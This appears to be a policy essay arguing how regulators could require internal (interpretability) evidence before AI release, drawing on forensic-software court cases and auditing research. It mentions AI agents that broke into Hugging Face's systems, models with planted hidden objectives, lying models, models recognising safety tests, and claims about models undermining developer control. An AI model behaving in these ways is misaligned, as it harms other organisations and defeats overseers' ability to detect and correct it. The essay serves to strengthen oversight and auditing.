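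The best reply is that behavioural tests have the same weakness, probably in a worse form. Another commenter on Nanda's post suggested that internal evidence might be more trustworthy in commercial models than in research models, because companies put so much effort into shaping what their products say. That seems plausible, but the advantage lasts only while developers don't shape the internals too, and a compulsory pass mark would give them a reason to. The objection is therefore much stronger against a fixed measure that developers know in advance than against investigators who choose their methods after the model is finished.

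### Cost and access

Cost should matter less for AI than it did in court, because one audit can serve everyone who uses the same version of a model. The burden would still be heavier for smaller developers, who would have to hire specialists who are hard to find or pay another organization to do the work, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind already employ interpretability teams.

Requiring internal evidence can also lead companies to withhold their products. Siems and colleagues acknowledge that a company with plenty of other customers might keep its software out of the courts to avoid disclosing how it works. An AI developer could likewise withhold a model from a country with strict rules. This would hurt people who would have benefited from the model, though few developers would readily give up a market as large as the European Union.

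One way to gain access to important information is to exempt it from trade-secret law. Keller and Aplin (2026), in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, think such exemptions would be uncertain, too broad and ineffective, and would rather give third parties a role in safeguarding the public interest. That seems sensible for frontier models, because the weights themselves are of little use to the public but would be very useful to thieves.

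### A trial and a release

Courts order disclosure partly because a particular person could go to prison. In *Pickett*, the New Jersey Appellate Division weighed a company's intellectual property against the defendant's "constitutional liberty interest". Garrett and Rudin add that American defendants have a right to confront the witnesses against them, which is of little use if the prosecution's expert can't say what the AI relied on.

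A criminal defendant can argue for a constitutional right to inspect forensic software, but the people put at risk by a model's release, who may number in the millions, have no constitutional right to inspect the model first. A regulator who wants internal evidence therefore needs a different justification.

How useful internal evidence has to be depends on why it is required. A defendant's right to examine evidence doesn't depend on whether such examinations usually find anything. But a regulator is trying to reduce harm to many people, so it should consider how often audits help or hinder that goal.

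Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous even though it passed its behavioural tests, and H the net harm if it is released. Let d be the chance that an internal audit catches a dangerous model, f the chance that it wrongly blocks a safe one, and B the benefit of releasing a safe one. The audit is worth requiring if

p × d × H > (1 − p) × f × B + the cost of the audit.

Suppose p is 0.5%, H is 1,000, B is 10 and f is 5%. Let d be 15%, about as often as Anthropic's agents found a planted objective with the translation tool. The left side is then 0.75 and the lost benefit on the right is about 0.5, so the audit is worth requiring if it costs less than about 0.25. If the harm H is only 100, the left side falls to 0.075 and the audit does more harm than good. The same is true if H stays at 1,000 but the false-alarm rate f rises to 10%, because the lost benefit then rises to about 1.

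These numbers are invented, and nobody knows p for a real model. But they show that a method that misses 85% of dangerous models can still be worth using when the possible harm is very large, and that in that case its false alarms matter about as much as its misses.

The criminal burden of proof doesn't fully apply to AI deployment decisions either. Prosecutors must prove guilt because criminal law treats convicting an innocent person as worse than freeing a guilty one. Blocking a good model can also hurt people, for instance by delaying medical research, so a general presumption against release needs more support than an analogy with criminal trials.

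The court in *Pickett* also relied on the fact that the defence couldn't identify a fault in code that only the company could see, and this reason does apply to AI. A developer knows far more about its model than any regulator does, so it is reasonable to make the developer produce the evidence and to count unexplained gaps against the developer. Requiring the challenger to point to a specific fault first, as in *Anderson*, would be a bad rule for AI.

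*Anderson* is also a poor guide because Judge Bove could leave many of the defence's complaints to cross-examination. Deployment decisions do not include cross-examination by default. The developer wants to release the model, the regulator may have limited staff, and nobody is responsible for proving the model unsafe. So doubts that a court could safely postpone have to be settled before release or assigned to someone to resolve afterwards.

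Judge Lemieux did not hold STRmix to the standards for aircraft controls because a lawyer could challenge a wrong number before it did any harm. An AI agent with permission to delete a company's files can do damage before anyone has a chance to challenge its mistake. By his reasoning, the agent's developer should have to meet a standard closer to the one for aircraft controls.

Some deployment decisions are easier to reverse than verdicts. A developer can withdraw a model within hours if it runs on the developer's own computers, while many of the subpostmasters convicted on evidence from Horizon waited more than a decade for a court to clear them. It is therefore reasonable to release such a model for low-risk uses on weaker evidence and keep monitoring it. A developer can't take back published weights, so the evidence has to be good enough before they are released.

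## Forms a requirement could take

A regulator could keep relying on behavioural tests, or it could refuse to let a developer release a model without internal evidence. Between these, it could require developers to disclose whatever internal evidence they relied on, let examiners inspect a model when someone shows a specific need, or give independent auditors standing access. Nobody has tried all five designs on the same software, so the entries in this table are inferences from the forensic cases and the Post Office scandal.

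| Requirement | FST's hidden function | Alcotest's buffer overflow | Horizon's false shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests alone | Caught only by comparing versions | Caught only if a test needed a third breath | Easily missed if rare |
| Disclosure | Caught if the laboratory reported the change | Missed unless Draeger already knew | Caught, since Fujitsu had records of known faults |
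| Inspection for a specific need | Caught five years late | Caught after a court order | Caught after years of litigation |
| Standing access for auditors | Probably caught in 2011 | Probably caught | Some bugs caught |
| Condition of release | Probably caught before use | Probably caught before use | Some bugs caught before use |

### Behavioural tests and disclosure

Behavioural tests require the least extra work, because developers already run them, and for some questions they are enough. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what auditors gain from deeper access, more queries and more computing power. When they measured how differently a small classifier treated two groups of people, more queries helped much more than seeing its internals, which barely helped because the bias is a difference between average outputs.

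But when a dishonest developer answered queries with the model's responses to other inputs, auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however many queries they made. With full access to the internals, their average AUROC rose from 0.5 to about 0.7. The models were tiny, but the experiment shows that more testing can't always replace access to the internals.

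Disclosure also takes little extra work, since the developer only reports evidence it already has. Amodei suggested something similar in his 2025 essay. Disclosure would have helped the subpostmasters more than anyone, but it fails when a developer hasn't looked for evidence or reports only the reassuring results. A rule could reduce these problems by requiring developers to list the internal tests they ran, or to state that they ran none.

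### Inspection when there is a specific reason

A regulator could borrow the *Pickett* test and order an inspection when someone shows a particular need for it. An attack on another company's computers or signs that a model recognises its safety tests would clearly justify one. Most developers would then avoid the cost of an inspection. But if a fault left no outward sign, nobody would have a reason to inspect, which was the difficulty for Anderson's lawyers.

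Poor terms can also make an inspection nearly useless. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on what Goyal and colleagues call the only external investigation. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't public. Their eighteen person-days were about an eighth of what METR later spent on its November assessment of Anthropic, and not much better than the three-day code review in *Caneiro*. An inspection order should at least guarantee a working copy of the exact model and enough time to use it.

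### Standing access and its terms

An auditor with standing access can inspect software without first having a reason to suspect a problem. If New York's laboratory had had such an auditor in 2011, the auditor could have read FST's new function before analysts used it on another case. Auditors would still miss things, just as the two firms that read the Alcotest's code missed its fuel-cell correction.

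*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) proposes three levels of access for external evaluators. Black-box access with basic information might suit a minor update. For a significant jump in ability, evaluators would also get some internal data and could train the model on their own examples. Full white-box access would suit a much larger jump, or a release that depends on the evaluators' findings.

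White-box access can be limited to part of a model. When Goyal and colleagues trained probes to detect lies in four openly available language models, nearly all the benefit of internal access came from the single layer closest to the output. With that layer and 100 transcripts, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 they reached with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers. A developer might share one layer more readily than the whole model. But a rule shouldn't specify which layer, since Anthropic's translation tool detected a planted objective at one layer but not at another.

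Deeper access takes up the developer's staff time and creates security risks. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators with white-box access might be able to reconstruct parts of the model, and that those who work for several companies could carry know-how from one to another. Other industries manage similar risks with temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and logs of every file opened. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes "clean rooms", isolated environments for analysing sensitive material, and "clean teams", people who see confidential information but take no part in their organisation's competitive decisions. Evaluators also need enough time. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 working days as adequate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

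A newer option lets outside evaluators test a model while each side keeps its secrets from the other. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory and sign a record of the software they are running. Google supplied the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and outside evaluators supplied private test prompts. Each side could check the signed record before sending anything, and the evaluators received only overall scores. The computing overhead was under 5%.

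The pilot ran only behavioural tests, though an enclave could presumably also run a probe and release just its score. The secrecy holds unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude. Google owned both the model and the cloud here, so the evaluators relied heavily on the chip makers.

Publication terms are the hardest to settle. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work, which is what Cybergenetics wanted in *Pickett*. It would be better to check what material the evaluators take away, because an auditor can't easily keep the next test secret if the company watches every test.

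Confidential access also means the public must trust the auditor instead of the developer, as NIST's reviewers pointed out about laboratories' private data. So it matters who the auditors are. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, calls for frontier companies not to own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. It also calls for evaluators to disclose their methods, findings and terms of access.

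Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the forum's more detailed standard is too weak. The standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and no disclosure rule can stop an evaluator from worrying about being invited back. That worry seems the most serious problem, but a regulator could remedy it fairly simply by assigning the auditors, as the European Commission can. Auditors then wouldn't lose access for writing a harsh report.

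Another weakness of voluntary access is that a company can refuse it. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute in September 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors that November, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that these fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised.

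### Internal evidence as a condition of release

Making internal evidence a condition of release gives developers the strongest reason to produce it. Under such a rule, New York's laboratory couldn't have put FST back into use until someone had examined the new code. The rule would also delay releases and sometimes block a good model because of a false alarm.

A fixed pass mark is the riskiest form of requirement, because developers can train a model to meet it. The rule could instead require developers to submit interpretability evidence before release and let the regulator weigh it alongside other evidence. That seems much better while the methods lack reliable error rates.

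A requirement that applies at release may also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model's final version couldn't have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for deception and wants to work inside AI companies, so it has an interest in this argument, but it is right about the timing. To prevent such attacks, a rule would have to apply before a developer lets a model act on the developer's own systems.

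### Grading an audit by its error rates

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a process model for investigating AI incidents in which confidence in a finding depends largely on the investigator's access to the system. In their example of a fraudulent financial assistant, they give high confidence to the provider's white-box finding, medium confidence to the firm's analysis of its own logs, and low confidence to the outside regulator's black-box tests. They call the model a first scaffold, not a validated standard.

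The level of access a method requires is a poor guide to how far to trust it, though. On some of the models in AuditBench, white-box tools made the investigator less successful. It would be better to grade a method by measuring how often it detects a fault that is there and how often it reports one that isn't.

Suppose 5% of models have a hidden objective, and an audit detects 75% of planted ones but also raises a false alarm on 10% of models without one. If auditors examined 2,000 models, they could expect these results:

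| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| No hidden objective | 190 | 1,710 | 1,900 |
| Total | 265 | 1,735 | 2,000 |

Of the 265 models that set off an alarm, 75 have a hidden objective, so an alarm raises the chance that a model has one from 5% to about 28%. A clean result lowers that chance to about 1.4% (25 in 1,735).

The same kind of calculation is used for DNA. The alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.75 / 0.10 = 7.5, which New York's laboratory would have labelled "limited" support. The alarm justifies further investigation but is weak grounds for banning a model. If a second method with the same error rates also raised an alarm, and the two methods' errors were independent, the chance would rise to about 75%.

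Estimating these rates precisely takes many tests. Suppose an audit method caught 15 of 20 planted objectives and wrongly flagged 2 of 20 clean models. Its measured detection rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 91%, and its measured false alarm rate would be 10%, with an interval of about 1% to 32%. Depending on where the true rates fall within those intervals, the chance that a flagged model has a hidden objective could be anywhere from 8% to 80%. With 200 models of each kind and the same measured rates, that range narrows to between 19% and 41%.

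Clean models are as important as faulty ones in such a test. All 56 models in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so its success rates don't show how often an investigator would wrongly report a fault in a clean model. False alarms are also hard to count. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their base model may have had faults of its own, so a guess that missed the planted behaviour could still have identified a real fault.

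### Why planted faults may mislead

These calculations assume that a method detects natural faults as often as planted ones, which there is good reason to doubt. Even among planted faults, the average success rate in AuditBench ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on how the researchers trained the models, and nobody knows which training best resembles how a real fault would develop.

Goyal and colleagues found a larger drop. They trained probes on lies that models told when prompted to deceive. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC on new examples of the same kind was 0.99. It fell to 0.67 on other kinds of lie, such as denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose. On one kind, the probes for two models performed close to chance. Training on more examples usually made the probes slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar lies, probably because they learned features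 specific to prompted lies.

If the audit in the worked example detected only 22% of natural hidden objectives, a clean result would lower the chance that the model has one from 5% to 4.4%, and an alarm would raise it to about 10%. A regulator should therefore treat a rate measured on planted faults as provisional and probably optimistic, and want it measured on models that several teams have trained in different ways.

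Real failures would make better test cases than planted ones. OpenAI presumably still has the weights of GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it cancelled after poor test results, and Anthropic has the early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered English questions in Russian. Auditors could examine models like these, mixed in with ordinary ones, without knowing which were which. There won't be many real failures, but even a few would be a useful check on the planted ones.

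### Safety cases

Internal evidence is easier to judge when it supports a specific claim. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks the overall claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each, so a reviewer can see where the argument is weak.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make about whether a model would undermine its developer's control:

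- Training did not reward the model for doing so.
- Strong tests suggest that it has no tendency to do so.
- It never tried to while the company was using it internally.
- Monitors would detect reasoning aimed at doing so.

Much of the evidence for these claims comes from outside the model, such as training records for the first claim and company logs for the third. Internal evidence matters most for the second, because the model may have recognised the tests, and for the fourth, if the model can plan without writing its plan down. All four claims must be true, and a developer that is 95% sure of each should be only 81% sure of all four if its doubts are independent.

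Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's claims. This partly answers Cotra's complaint that companies rarely make falsifiable claims, because a safety case would require them to make some.

A safety case for TrueAllele would have needed separate evidence that the method was sound and that the code implemented it. Judges would then have found it harder to overlook how little public evidence supported the claim about the code.

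### What a submission should contain

A useful submission of internal evidence would have six parts. The first, second and fifth draw on published proposals, and the other three are inferences from the forensic cases and auditing research.

- The claim at issue, including the use it covers. "The model is safe" is too vague, but "the model does not hide failed tests when it writes software" is something an auditor could disprove. In *Anderson*, it was easy to mistake the chance of a coincidental match for the chance of any error at all.

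- The exact model version. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want a verifiable, dated record that ties each observed behaviour to the model, its settings, and the documents and tools it was using. The studies cited in *Pickett*, according to Upturn, all covered older versions of TrueAllele.

- The method and its results in blind tests, with both error rates and the number of models tested. Someone other than the developer should choose the models and keep the answers secret. TrueAllele's inventor co-wrote nearly all of its peer-reviewed studies.

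- An intervention that checks the explanation. If the developer attributes a behaviour to some internal pattern, it should change that pattern and report what happens, along with the effect of a random change of the same size. With FST, it took this kind of test to show that the hidden function had moved results in both directions.

- Negative findings, with the time, tools and access behind them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun would have investigators record whatever they couldn't reach. A regulator could otherwise give a cursory search too much credit, as the judge in *Caneiro* did. The submission should also include any method that found something worrying when the others didn't.

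- A rule for retesting after changes, which the developer and regulator agree in advance. New York's laboratory chose its own minimal check after recoding FST. An AI developer could easily do the same, and Charnock and colleagues note that a model can change significantly even during a 20-day evaluation. Any new training should trigger a repeat of the main tests, with results compared case by case. Totals alone can hide a change, as the count of false inclusions did with FST.

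Most of this would cost little for a developer that had already done the work. Blind tests are the expensive part, because someone has to train hundreds of models with known faults and hundreds without. Developers could share that cost, and a regulator could reuse the models as long as they stayed secret and still resembled current ones.
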